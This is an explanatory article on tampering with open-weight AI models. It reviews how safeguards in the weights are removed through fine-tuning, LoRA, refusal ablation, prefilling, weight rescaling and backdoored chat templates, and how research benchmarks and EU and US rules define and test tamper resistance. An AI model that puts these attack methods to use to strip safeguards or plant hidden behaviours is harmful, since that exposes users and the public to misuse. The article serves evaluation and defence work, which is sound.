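# What counts as tampering with an open-weight AI model

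## What does an open-weight release give the person who downloads it?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model responds to text. Developers who publish them usually withhold the training data and training code. This is why Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) prefer the term "open-weight" to the looser "open source" in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models.

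Before release, most developers train the model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon, or try to keep dangerous knowledge out of it. But anyone who holds the weights can change them, and some changes weaken these safeguards. Researchers call this tampering, although papers and laws differ on which changes the word covers. A growing number of safeguards are labeled "tamper-resistant", and how much that label means depends on which changes somebody tried. Following one question through a model is the easiest way to see the range of possible changes.

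### From a question to an answer

Hugging Face, which runs the largest platform for sharing open models, gives a harmless example in its guide *Chat templates*. A system message tells the model to talk like a pirate, and a user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting.

The chat software stores these as two separate messages, each labeled with its role. A language model can only continue a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a small program called the chat template combines both messages into one string. It puts a marker before each message to show whose words follow, and ends the string with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without that last marker, the model may continue the user's question instead of answering it. The tokenizer then splits the string into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary.

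The model then uses its weights to process the tokens. It looks up each token's number in a table to get a list of numbers called the token's embedding. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer the model combines a token's list with the lists of earlier tokens, multiplies by that layer's weights, and passes on a revised list. These intermediate lists are called activations. They depend on the weights and the input, and they exist only while the model runs.

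After the last layer the model computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. A decoding rule turns the scores into a choice. The usual rule first converts scores z into probabilities,

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

and then draws a token at random according to them. T is the temperature, a setting whose default value, according to Hugging Face, is 1. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that only three tokens compete to open the pirate's answer, "Matey", "None" and "A", with scores of 3, 2 and 0. At T = 1 "Matey" has a probability of about 71% and "A" under 4%. At T = 2 "Matey" falls to 55% and "A" rises to 12%, with no change to any weight. The software adds the chosen token to the sequence and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. The tokenizer turns the numbers back into text, and the user reads that humans, matey, cannot eat helicopters.

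Each of these steps corresponds to a file or a piece of software that the downloader now has. The table uses the files of OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* as they stood in October 2025.

| Step | Where it sits | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template | chat_template.jinja, 16.7 kB | Edit a text file |
| Tokenizer | tokenizer.json, 27.9 MB, plus two small settings files | Edit or replace the files |
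| Embeddings, layers, scores | 15 weight files, about 65 GB together; config.json describes the architecture | Train further, edit, merge with another model, store at lower precision |
| Activations | No file, only the memory of the machine that runs the model | Add code that reads or alters them during a run |
| Decoding rule | Defaults in generation_config.json, 177 bytes; the rule itself in the software that runs the model | Change a setting or write another rule |

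The weights make up nearly all of the download's size, but the small files also affect how the model behaves. OpenAI revised the chat template and the generation settings after the first upload without changing the weight files. Anyone else can do the same to their own copy.

Many people never see these files separately. Hugging Face's *GGUF* describes a format that packs a model's weights and metadata into a single file, often at reduced numerical precision so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, counted over 1.8 million such files in roughly 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face in April 2026. Developers typically publish only the full-precision weights, and users rely heavily on volunteers for the smaller versions, so people often download a model that a stranger has repackaged.

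### Why only the weights still hold a safeguard

When a company hosts a model on its own servers, every step in the table happens there. The user sends messages and receives text. The company can filter inputs and outputs, watch for patterns of abuse, close accounts, and withdraw a model that turns out badly. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe one such withdrawal in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering, and OpenAI went back to the old one. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, which by the paper's count had more than 3 million downloads a month.

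A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, and Casper and colleagues think this is valuable, but the filter is a separate program that a person running the model at home can choose not to start. That person also sends no logs to anyone. The gpt-oss-120b release also includes a licence and a usage policy, which may matter in court but do not affect the model's computation.

For someone who controls the machine an open-weight model runs on, the only safeguards that remain are those that training has put into the weights. Tse and colleagues call safety training the only mitigation that still applies after release, which is fair for that person but too strong for everyone else. If a business runs the model for its customers, the filters and the safety instructions in the model's template still constrain the customers, but not the business.

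### Refusal and missing knowledge

Safeguards in the weights come in two kinds, and an attacker has a different job with each.

A model with refusal training still contains dangerous knowledge, so an attacker only needs to suppress the refusals. Tse and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo safety training, and that the attacker does not have to collect them because the aligned model will generate them when prompted.

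A model that lacks hazardous knowledge cannot give a useful answer to a harmful request even when it complies, so an attacker has to restore the knowledge first. A developer can filter hazardous documents out of the training data so the model never learns their content, or use unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge the model already has. The evidence favours filtering. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which filtered models resisted hostile fine-tuning (further training on new data) far better than models patched afterwards. Unlearning has often hidden knowledge without removing it, and in one case fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples brought it back. In the work that Casper and colleagues survey, filtering gave more durable protection when it covered a whole field of science, but not when it targeted niche scientific topics or simple tendencies such as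 toxicity.

It is easy to test for the wrong kind of safeguard. If a tester removes the refusals from a filtered model and counts how often it complies, the count may be very high even though the answers are useless. If the tester gives a knowledge exam to a model that has the knowledge but refuses to share it, the low score may reflect the refusals rather than a lack of knowledge.

### Who changes a released model

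Some users want to misuse a model, so they take one that refuses harmful requests and make it comply. This often works on current models. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested Z.AI's GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can build complete cyber exploits on its own. Using simple techniques, they got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, cite the same release as an example of care, because vetted security partners tested the model before the public received the weights. Both accounts can be right, since a staged release controls when the public gets the weights but doesn't strengthen the model's safeguards.

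Many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove a safeguard, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, but they don't need the skill if someone else has already done it. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might exploit a model into four tiers, from ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools to organisations with the resources of a developer. They stress that a capable team can strip the safeguards once and publish the result for everyone else to download. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 the platform held more than 6,500 models with tags that advertise missing safeguards. Not everybody who makes or downloads one plans harm. The developer of one popular stripping tool told him that it "turns a model into an answering machine". Whatever the motive, someone only has to remove a model's safeguards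 once, so a safeguard that stops the average user but not a professional team may protect very little.

A distributor may instead want to harm the model's next users. Fogel and colleagues study someone who alters the chat template but not the weights, then republishes the file under a trustworthy-looking name for a well-meaning developer to download. The altered model may refuse harmful requests as before, in which case a test that counts refusals would not detect the change.

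A developer can also weaken a safeguard by accident. For example, a model that a firm fine-tunes on harmless data from its own business can become more willing to answer harmful requests. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) calls this accidental tampering and tests for it alongside malicious tampering. Because this developer isn't looking for the most damaging setting, they would like to know what ordinary fine-tuning usually does. A worst-case figure helps them only if it is low, since an innocent change can't do more damage than the worst permitted one. A high figure doesn't show how much damage ordinary fine-tuning usually does.

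People with opposite intentions can make the same edit to the same file, so a claim about a safeguard is easier to check if it lists changes and leaves out motives.

### The five parts of a tamper-resistance claim

Anyone who calls a model tamper-resistant should specify what property the safeguard protects, what changes the attacker may make, what budget the attacker has, what general ability the model must keep, and what measure determines whether the safeguard is broken. Hossain and colleagues specify all five in their tests of 21 open-weight models.

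- The protected property is refusal of harmful requests.
- The permitted changes are, in principle, anything that full access to weights and activations allows. In practice nine attacks stand in for that access.
- The attack budget is a search of 40 trials, with different settings, for each pairing of a model with an attack.
- The utility constraint rules out any attack that costs the model more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.
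- The measure of failure is StrongREJECT, an automatic grader that scores answers from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they are.

On these terms every one of the 21 models failed badly. The worst attack on each pushed its score above 0.74.

The budget is perhaps the weakest of the five, because 40 trials on a large model take far more computing than 40 on a small one, and the number of trials doesn't show this. Still, stating a budget is better than leaving it out. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that no defence has withstood more than several hundred when outsiders attacked it.

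The harm scores also depend on the utility constraint. When Hossain and colleagues let the attacked models lose 20% of their ability, the scores rose further. With no constraint, some models scored as very harmful after losing much of the ability that would make them dangerous. The constraint is meant to exclude such cases, though Hossain and colleagues concede that a successful attack may not always have to meet it.

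### The worst case over a set of changes

The five parts fit into one expression. Let A be the set of permitted changes. For each change a in A, let c(a) be its cost, u(a) the utility of the changed model, and h(a) the harm it does by the chosen measure. Then

H_A(b) = max { h(a) : a in A, c(a) ≤ b, u(a) ≥ u_min }

is the greatest harm reachable by any change in A that costs at most b and keeps utility at or above the floor u_min. The protected property and the measure of failure together fix h. A tamper-resistance claim is an upper limit on H_A(b), for instance that harm stays under 15%. "No change" always belongs to A, so H can't be lower than the harm the model does as released.

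Suppose someone adds changes to the list, so that A grows into a larger set A′. Every change that qualified before still qualifies, because its cost, utility and harm are the same. The maximum is now taken over the old candidates and possibly some new ones, so H_A′(b) ≥ H_A(b), which means that enlarging the set either raises the worst case or leaves it unchanged.

In an example with invented numbers, the budget is 10 hours of computing and the floor is 90% of the original utility.

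| Change | Cost (hours) | Utility kept | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 2% |
| Short fine-tuning | 8 | 96% | 11% |
| Long fine-tuning | 30 | 95% | 70% |
| Light edit of activations | 1 | 97% | 64% |
| Heavy edit of activations | 1 | 60% | 90% |
| Lower numerical precision | 1 | 98% | 4% |

If A contains only fine-tuning and "no change", H is 11%, because long fine-tuning exceeds the budget. The developer can then truthfully claim that harm stays under 15%. Adding the activation edits raises H to 64%, not counting the heavy edit, which ruins the model. Adding lower precision as well leaves H at 64%. The released model is the same in all three cases, but a developer who tests fewer kinds of change will, other things equal, publish a lower H.

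In a real test, the measured figure is a lower bound on H, because H is a true maximum and the tester finds only the worst of the changes they tried. A tester who spreads a fixed number of trials over more attacks may report a lower figure, because each attack is searched less thoroughly. Whoever defines the set A also has to decide whether one change may follow another. If A lists fine-tuning and weight edits only as separate entries, it does not cover an edit followed by fine-tuning.

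In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) fix a level of success and ask how many training updates an attacker needs to reach it. A guarantee for a whole family of attacks must then hold for the fastest attack in the family, so adding attacks can lower the guaranteed number of updates but never raise it.

Researchers fine-tuned two versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, one trained on heavily filtered data and one on unfiltered data, on questions about hazardous biology. After 293 updates, the filtered model answered 58.5% of the training questions correctly and the unfiltered model 68.9%. This apparent benefit of filtering disappeared when the researchers edited the filtered model's weights before fine-tuning. They multiplied one group of attention weights by a constant and divided a matching group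 by the same constant. The two edits cancel, so the model's answers stay the same, but later training moves the weights differently. The step takes a single pass over those weights and no data. With it, the filtered model reached 69.3%.

Rosati and colleagues conclude that the apparent resistance was an artefact of how the weights happened to be scaled. That may go too far. On questions held out of the training set, the rescaled model rose from 45.3% to 54.0%, still short of the unfiltered model's 60.0%, and results varied by several points across only three runs. The unfiltered model also kept its original scale, and a helpful rescaling might have sped it up too. The effect of rescaling on the filtered model's own score is harder to dispute. A claim that covered only fine-tuning would have been correct at 58.5%, but it would have missed an easy edit that added about eleven points.

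## How have papers and laws defined tampering?

Some published definitions of tampering include the rescaling that Rosati, Carbo and colleagues applied before fine-tuning, because it changes the weights, while others exclude it because it involves no training. The definition matters when reading a claim of tamper resistance, since researchers who define tampering narrowly have little reason to test anything else. Even a broad definition doesn't guarantee broad tests, because most of the researchers who have defined tampering tested less than their own definition covers.

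### Definitions built on fine-tuning

The narrowest definitions equate tampering with fine-tuning. *TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) uses the word for fine-tuning that removes a model's safety guardrails. The attacker has full access to the weights, but all four attacks in the paper are full-parameter fine-tuning, which updates every weight in the model, and each lasts 500 training steps. The paper doesn't test adapters (LoRA), small sets of added weights that an attacker trains while the original weights stay fixed, although they make fine-tuning cheaper and so are an obvious choice for an attacker with little money.

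*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) defines a "harmful fine-tuning attack" rather than tampering in general, and presents a defence against it called RepNoise. The attacker takes a model that refuses harmful requests and trains it on harmful prompts paired with the answers they want. The attack succeeds once the model's harmfulness exceeds the highest level the defender will accept. The defence works if exceeding that level takes more training steps than the attacker's budget allows.

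This definition is precise, but it measures resistance only in training steps. Someone who edits the model's activations or writes the first words of its answer takes no training steps, so the definition doesn't measure resistance to those attacks. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that their work is limited to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. They leave reinforcement learning, attacks on activations and changes to decoding for future work. They also tested adversarial prompts and found that RepNoise made the model neither safer nor less safe against them, but they treat prompts as a separate problem.

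*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) defines a tampering attack more widely, as one that directly modifies a model's weights. That wording covers merging two models, pruning (removing weights) and the rescaling by Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, but not jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. The definition also excludes anyone prepared to use a large fraction of the computing that the original training took, because they could train their own model without safeguards.

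Tamirisa and colleagues call a safeguard tamper-resistant if it stays effective "across a broad range of strong test-time adversarial attacks", but their tests were much narrower. They attacked their own defence, TAR, with up to 26 adversaries, all of which used supervised fine-tuning. The adversaries varied in training data, optimization algorithm, number of steps and several other settings, and included both adapters and full-parameter training.

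The researchers' threat model excludes jailbreaking adversaries, but their measurements include jailbreaks. To test whether refusal survives fine-tuning, they fine-tune the model and then count how often jailbreak prompts from a standard collection succeed. The result measures the combined effect of fine-tuning and jailbreaking, which is probably more useful because a real attacker can use both.

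### Definitions that reach past the weights

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) count changes to a model's weights or its activations, the numbers it computes while running, as tampering. They test six tampering attacks, of which three are forms of fine-tuning, one is a form of pruning, and two disturb the activations. They classify their five prompt-based attacks separately, as "input-space" attacks. Among the papers with experiments, this one comes closest to testing everything its definition covers, but it doesn't test merging or direct edits to the weights.

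Some changes are hard to classify even within this scheme. In their review of earlier work, Che and colleagues list a study of quantization among attacks on activations. But quantization usually means storing the weights at lower numerical precision, which changes the activations only as a consequence. One of their own attacks is equally hard to classify because it alters the embeddings of the input tokens, which makes it about as close to a prompt as to a change in the model.

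Hossain and colleagues define tampering in nearly the same way, as modifying a model's weights or internal representations. Eight of the nine attacks in their benchmark fine-tune the model, and the ninth perturbs its embeddings. They also mention refusal ablation, which removes the direction in a model's activations that carries refusal. They state that they implement every type of attack they mention, but refusal ablation isn't among the nine. The 21 models they compare include a version of Llama 3 with a defence called ReFAT, which simulates refusal ablation during training so that the model learns to withstand it. The published comparison therefore doesn't test ReFAT against the attack it was built to resist.

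The widest definition is in the review by Casper and colleagues, who want developers to evaluate models under threats from "fine-tuning, steering, model editing, pruning, or other interventions". Steering means pushing a model's activations in a chosen direction while it runs. They later add merging, quantization, distillation and the insertion of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. Distillation fits the list less well because it trains a second model to imitate the first and leaves the released model unchanged.

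The review contains no experiments of its own. Casper and colleagues rightly complain that researchers have mainly tested fine-tuning. They also say that nobody has yet studied the other threats adversarially alongside tamper-resistant training methods. That seems too strong for pruning and for attacks on activations, because Che, Casper and colleagues had already tried both on models trained with TAR and RepNoise.

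The phrase "other interventions" ensures that the definition misses nothing, but it leaves the list open-ended. Nobody can test every item on such a list, and a developer can't tell from it whether a new decoding rule counts as tampering.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 paper from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, considers manipulation of prompts as well as weights. It argues that people who run a model themselves may not need to change the weights, because manipulating prompts or activations takes far fewer resources. The paper therefore recommends testing at the level of prompts, representations and weights before release. Its experiments cover two of these levels. One attack combines a malicious system prompt with prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer, and the other is refusal ablation. Safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning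 proved brittle under both attacks.

In the table, "tested" means the researchers ran at least one such change as a form of tampering. "Included" means their wording covers the change, but they did not test it. "Deferred" means they left it for future work. "No" means it falls outside their definition, even if they tested it under another name.

| Source | Fine-tuning | Other weight edits | Lower precision | Activations | Prompts and prefilling | Decoding rule |
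|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dahlgren and Muhamed (TamperTest) | Tested | No | No | No | No | No |
| Rosati and colleagues (RepNoise) | Tested | No | No | Deferred | No | Deferred |
| Tamirisa and colleagues (TAR) | Tested | Included | Included | No | No | No |
| Che and colleagues | Tested | Tested (pruning) | Included | Tested | No | No |
| Hossain and colleagues (TamperBench) | Tested | Included | Included | Tested (embeddings) | No | No |
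| Casper and colleagues | Included | Included | Included | Included | No | Unclear |
| *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* | Included | Included | Included | Tested | Tested | No |

None of the seven definitions mentions the tokenizer or the chat template. Every paper that ran an experiment tested fine-tuning, except the workshop paper.

### What an attacker has and what an attacker does

In most of these papers, the attacker has full access to the model but uses little of that access. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) objects to this, arguing that refusal ablation and prefilling already fall within the threat model that recent fine-tuning safeguards are meant to address, and that attackers are likely to try them first because neither requires training.

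Anyone with unrestricted access to a model's weights can use both refusal ablation and prefilling, but the two differ under the definition that Tamirisa and colleagues use for TAR. If the attacker writes refusal ablation into the weights, it modifies them directly, so it is one of the attacks TAR is meant to resist. Prefilling only adds text for the model to continue, so Tamirisa and colleagues would probably group it with jailbreaks, which they exclude.

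There are reasonable arguments for concentrating on fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* describes it as the most expressive class of attacks, and with enough training an attacker can change the weights greatly. Testing every possible attack would also be impractical, because even a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in its learning rate, number of steps and training algorithm, as Casper and colleagues point out.

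The argument from expressiveness is strongest when the attacker's budget is very large. If H_A(b) is the greatest harm an attacker can reach using the changes in A within a budget b, then with a very large b, fine-tuning could match almost anything that another edit to the weights could do. But no claim of tamper resistance is true at such a budget. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that defenders can only hope to make it onerous. Claims of resistance are therefore claims about limited budgets, under which an edit that takes few resources may achieve what the attacker could not achieve by training. Leaving such edits out of A matters most in the cases where a resistance claim could be true.

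### What official texts ask of developers

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) focuses on developers' duties. It gives developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) a voluntary way to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. It covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web copy of the text. Researchers often run tampering experiments on models of around 8 billion parameters, which typically fall well below the 10^25 threshold.

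Companies that sign the code promise safeguards that hold up well enough "under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", given how they release the model. Tamirisa and colleagues would count fine-tuning attacks as tampering, but not jailbreaking. The code doesn't separate the two, and the distinction matters little there because the promise is about whether the safeguards are robust, whatever route the attacker takes. But the code lists these attacks only as examples, which leaves open whether a company must also test refusal ablation or a changed decoding rule.

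Another commitment narrows this gap by requiring signatories, when they test a model's capabilities, to at least match the ability of relevant misusers to draw those capabilities out. Hugging Face already hosts "abliterated" models, whose makers have written refusal ablation into the weights, so a company releasing an open-weight model could hardly argue that relevant misusers can't use the technique. Under this standard, signatories must test more changes as attackers learn new ones, even if the text is never amended.

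Under the European Commission's code, evaluation teams should also receive, where appropriate, the model's activations, its gradients (which show how a small change to each weight would affect the output) and its logits (the scores a decoding rule uses to pick the next token). They should also get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. With this access, a team could test changes to activations and decoding, though no provision calls for testing both.

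For open-weight models, the code's glossary may matter more than its examples. In assessing systemic risk, "model" generally refers to all the versions that together create the risk, including advanced versions with limited or no safeguards. Signatories must also report to the EU's AI Office how the risk with safeguards in place compares with the risk from the fully elicited model. If a developer finds the risk acceptable even without safeguards, it hardly matters how an attacker might remove them. If the developer relies on safeguards to make the risk acceptable, the code requires tests whose breadth and depth match that reliance, and the developer has to decide which changes to test.

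The code's opening recitals are broader than its examples. In them, signatories recognise that they should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, other software that may incorporate the model, because such software can affect how well safeguards work. A generous reading would include the program that applies the decoding rule or the chat template. The code also uses the word "tampering" in a list of measures against insiders, where it refers to interference with training data.

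In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary guidance, AI 800-1, on a related subject: managing the risk that people misuse foundation models. It published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. Like the European code, the guidance covers what a developer should do about misuse. It doesn't specify who is responsible for a copy that somebody else has changed.

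### Who is responsible for a modified model

The AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, so European officials had to decide when someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Even then, the modifier's only obligation is to document the modification. The guidelines from the European Commission (2025) include two methods for estimating training computing, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's architecture.

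A third of the original computing is far more than tampering usually takes. Each attack by Dahlgren and Muhamed processes at most about 8 million tokens. Some of the models they attack belong to the Llama 3 family, which Meta trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens. For full-parameter training of the same model, computing grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so a third of the original would be about 5 trillion tokens. An attacker would have to run an 8-million-token attack about 600,000 times to reach the threshold. Refusal ablation would never reach it, because the method involves no training.

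A company could also cross the threshold without doing anything that people concerned with security would call tampering with a safeguard. For example, it might use half as much compute as the model's original training to teach it medicine and several new languages, and leave its refusals as strong as before.

The Commission uses the one-third rule to decide who must document a model and answer to the regulator, and it has good reason to spare the many firms that adapt a model slightly for their own use. Security testers need to find out what an attacker can do to the model. Someone who removes every refusal with an hour of computing is one of the main attackers they should consider, even though that person may have used too little compute for the regulator to treat them as a provider. A company therefore misreads the one-third rule if it cites it as evidence that small modifications are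 harmless.

It is unclear how firm the rule is. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, describes the computing figure as an indicative criterion and reads the underlying test as whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A regulator might argue that someone who strips the safeguards from a very capable model using very little computing power has significantly increased its systemic risk, even though that person would not be a provider under the FAQ's wording.

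California's legislature tried another way of assigning responsibility in SB 1047, a bill on the safety of very large models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill defined a model's "derivatives" to include unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, copies with post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning, and copies fine-tuned with less than a set amount of computing. A copy fine-tuned with more than that could count as a new model with a new developer.

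This list is broader than most of the research definitions, and it is unusual in explicitly naming changes other than fine-tuning. Its purpose was also different, because the original developer's duty of care extended to derivatives and a broad definition kept responsibility with the company that had trained the model. Even an unmodified copy could count as a derivative, which is the clearest example of the list including something that no security researcher would call tampering.

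### Part, access or effect

The research definitions and the laws use three different criteria, sometimes in combination. Each criterion gives clear answers in most cases but a strange answer in at least one.

Most researchers define tampering by which part of the model changes. This is easy to check, since anyone can compare a file with the original, and testers know where to look. But this approach classifies refusal ablation inconsistently. An attacker can edit the weights, or leave them unchanged and use an activation hook, a piece of code that alters the activations during each run. Tamirisa and colleagues' definition covers the weight edit but not the hook, even if both make the model refuse equally rarely.

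A definition could instead depend on the access a change requires, and count only changes that someone needs the weights to make. This would isolate the extra risk a developer creates by publishing the weights, which is the risk that matters in deciding whether to release them. But it would classify identical operations differently. Che and colleagues mention earlier work in which researchers got past GPT-3.5's safeguards by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples. OpenAI has never published that model's weights, and customers fine-tune it through a service on the company's servers. Under this definition, that fine-tuning would not be tampering, but the same training on a downloaded Llama model would be if the attacker did it in a way the service didn't offer.

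The remaining criterion is effect, by which a change is tampering if it weakens a safeguard. This criterion doesn't count ordinary adaptation as tampering. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, for instance, require that a defended model remain trainable on harmless tasks, so they can't treat fine-tuning as objectionable in itself. But the criterion requires agreement on which effects count, and researchers disagree. Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply a model's safety by its general capability at each stage of an attack, so a model whose abilities collapse gets a low score for tamper resistance. Hossain and colleagues discard attacks that reduce the model's abilities too much, so the same collapse can make a model look more resistant.

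The rescaling by Rosati, Carbo and colleagues is an even harder case for the effect criterion, because it weakens nothing until someone fine-tunes the rescaled model. A tester who judged each change separately would call the rescaling harmless and attribute all the damage to the later fine-tuning.

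## Does resistance to one kind of fine-tuning carry over to others?

An attacker can combine training data and settings in far more ways than any test covers, even without rescaling the weights first. Good results for RepNoise and TAR, two of the best-known defences, mostly did not carry over from the tested combinations to others.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Training software compares the model's predictions with the text it should produce and computes a loss, a number that is high when the predictions are poor. It then uses the gradient of the loss to move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate controls the size of the step. Full fine-tuning updates every weight this way. It changes each weight matrix W to W' = W + ΔW, where each entry of ΔW can take any value.

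Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method that restricts the change to a product of two thin matrices:

W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is small. Training leaves W fixed and adjusts only A and B. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before when training begins.

Hu and colleagues' main example, the largest GPT-3 model, has matrices of 12,288 by 12,288, or 150,994,944 weights each. With r = 4, B and A each hold 49,152 numbers, for a total of 98,304, about 1,500 times fewer than the full matrix. They adapted only some of the matrices, so the saving for the whole model was larger. The file of trained weights shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB, and the memory needed for training fell from 1.2 TB to 350 GB.

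Someone who has trained an adapter can merge it into the model by computing W + BA once and saving the result as an ordinary weight matrix. They can instead keep A and B in a small separate file and let the software add their contribution during each run. The outputs are the same apart from rounding, because (W + BA)x = Wx + BAx for any input x.

As with refusal ablation, defining tampering as a change to the weights would cover the merged version but not the separate file. The model behaves the same either way, so a claim that covers fine-tuning should cover both.

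A model can withstand full fine-tuning and still be vulnerable to LoRA. Full fine-tuning can in principle make any change that LoRA can, because LoRA's update BA is one possible ΔW. Resistance to full fine-tuning would therefore guarantee resistance to LoRA if attackers searched all possible weights for the most harmful ones. In practice, training follows a single path, which depends on the gradient at each step and on which weights are free to move. A defence can block the path that full fine-tuning takes without blocking the one that LoRA takes.

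### How RepNoise and TAR try to resist training

RepNoise is a round of extra training that the developer carries out before release. Rosati and colleagues minimize a loss with three parts:

L = L_harmless + α · L_noise − β · L_harmful

L_harmless is the prediction loss on harmless text, and minimizing it keeps the model useful. L_harmful is the loss on harmful answers, and its minus sign means training makes the model worse at producing them. L_noise measures how far the model's activations on harmful text are from random noise. The constants α and β set the balance between the three terms.

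Rosati and colleagues included the noise term because a model can become bad at writing harmful text through changes to little more than its last layers. The earlier layers then still hold the information needed to write it, and fine-tuning soon restores the ability. When they left out the noise term, their strongest attacks raised the model's harmfulness score to as much as 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is no better than an undefended model. With the noise term, no attack in their main comparison raised the score above 0.13, while the undefended model reached between 0.47 and 0.74. The protection vanished when they kept the first ten layers fixed during the defence training, which supports their view that the defence has to change the earlier layers too.

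The original paper also reported that higher learning rates and more data could defeat RepNoise, as could training on a different collection of harmful questions. So resistance didn't reliably carry over from one harmful dataset to a similar one.

TAR takes another approach, which is to rehearse attacks in advance. Tamirisa and colleagues begin with an ordinary safeguard. For hazardous knowledge, they train the model so that its activations on hazardous text point in random directions. This first safeguard is easy to remove, and the second stage is meant to harden it. In simplified form, the second stage looks for weights θ that minimize

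λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

where E is the average over a set of simulated attacks and the two λs are weightings. Each round starts with a simulated attack, in which the software fine-tunes the current model for 64 steps, usually on hazardous text. At points along the way it computes the outer loss, L_TR, on other hazardous text. It then goes back to the weights from before the attack and adjusts them so that the same attack would end with a lower outer loss. L_retain keeps the model's general abilities intact. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds.

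Computing the exact gradient would require tracing how each original weight influences all 64 steps of the attack, which is impractical for a model with billions of weights. TAR therefore treats the attack as a fixed shift of the weights and applies the gradient from the attacked model directly to the original one.

The choice of outer loss mattered a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to make the attacker's own loss as high as possible, it learned to make that loss spike in the first few steps of the attack, after which the loss quickly fell again. They chose entropy instead, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. TAR rewards high entropy after the attack, so the attacked model should guess almost at random when it reads hazardous text.

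The biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, has four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. The TAR model scored 28.1% on it before any attack and averaged 35.2% after 26 attacks, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model. The best of the other methods tested averaged 61.3% after the attacks. TAR also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge that left out related subjects, from 67.3% to 54.7%.

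All six attacks rehearsed in TAR for biology used full-parameter training. Some of the resistance carried over to attacks that had not been rehearsed, since the test attacks ran for 500 steps rather than 64. Rehearsing one kind of attack also seemed to improve resistance to others. An early version of TAR failed against attacks that combined harmless and hazardous data in two stages, which raised accuracy to 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step attack of this kind to the rehearsals, that figure fell to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. The two test attacks of this kind can account for only about 2 of those 10 points, so most of the improvement came from the other 24.

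### The same attacks, run again

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested both defences by attacking the models that the defences' inventors had released. They used only fine-tuning, and for the main tests they kept the original datasets and most of the original settings. For TAR, they tested only hazardous biology. Their results are hard to dismiss because the defences were meant to stop this kind of attack.

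Qi and colleagues first changed only the random seed, the number that determines the order in which the software shuffles the training examples. The RepNoise code had shuffling switched off, so the attack always gave the same result. They switched it on and ran each attack five times. The published scores fell within the range of their results, but at two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs produced a model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

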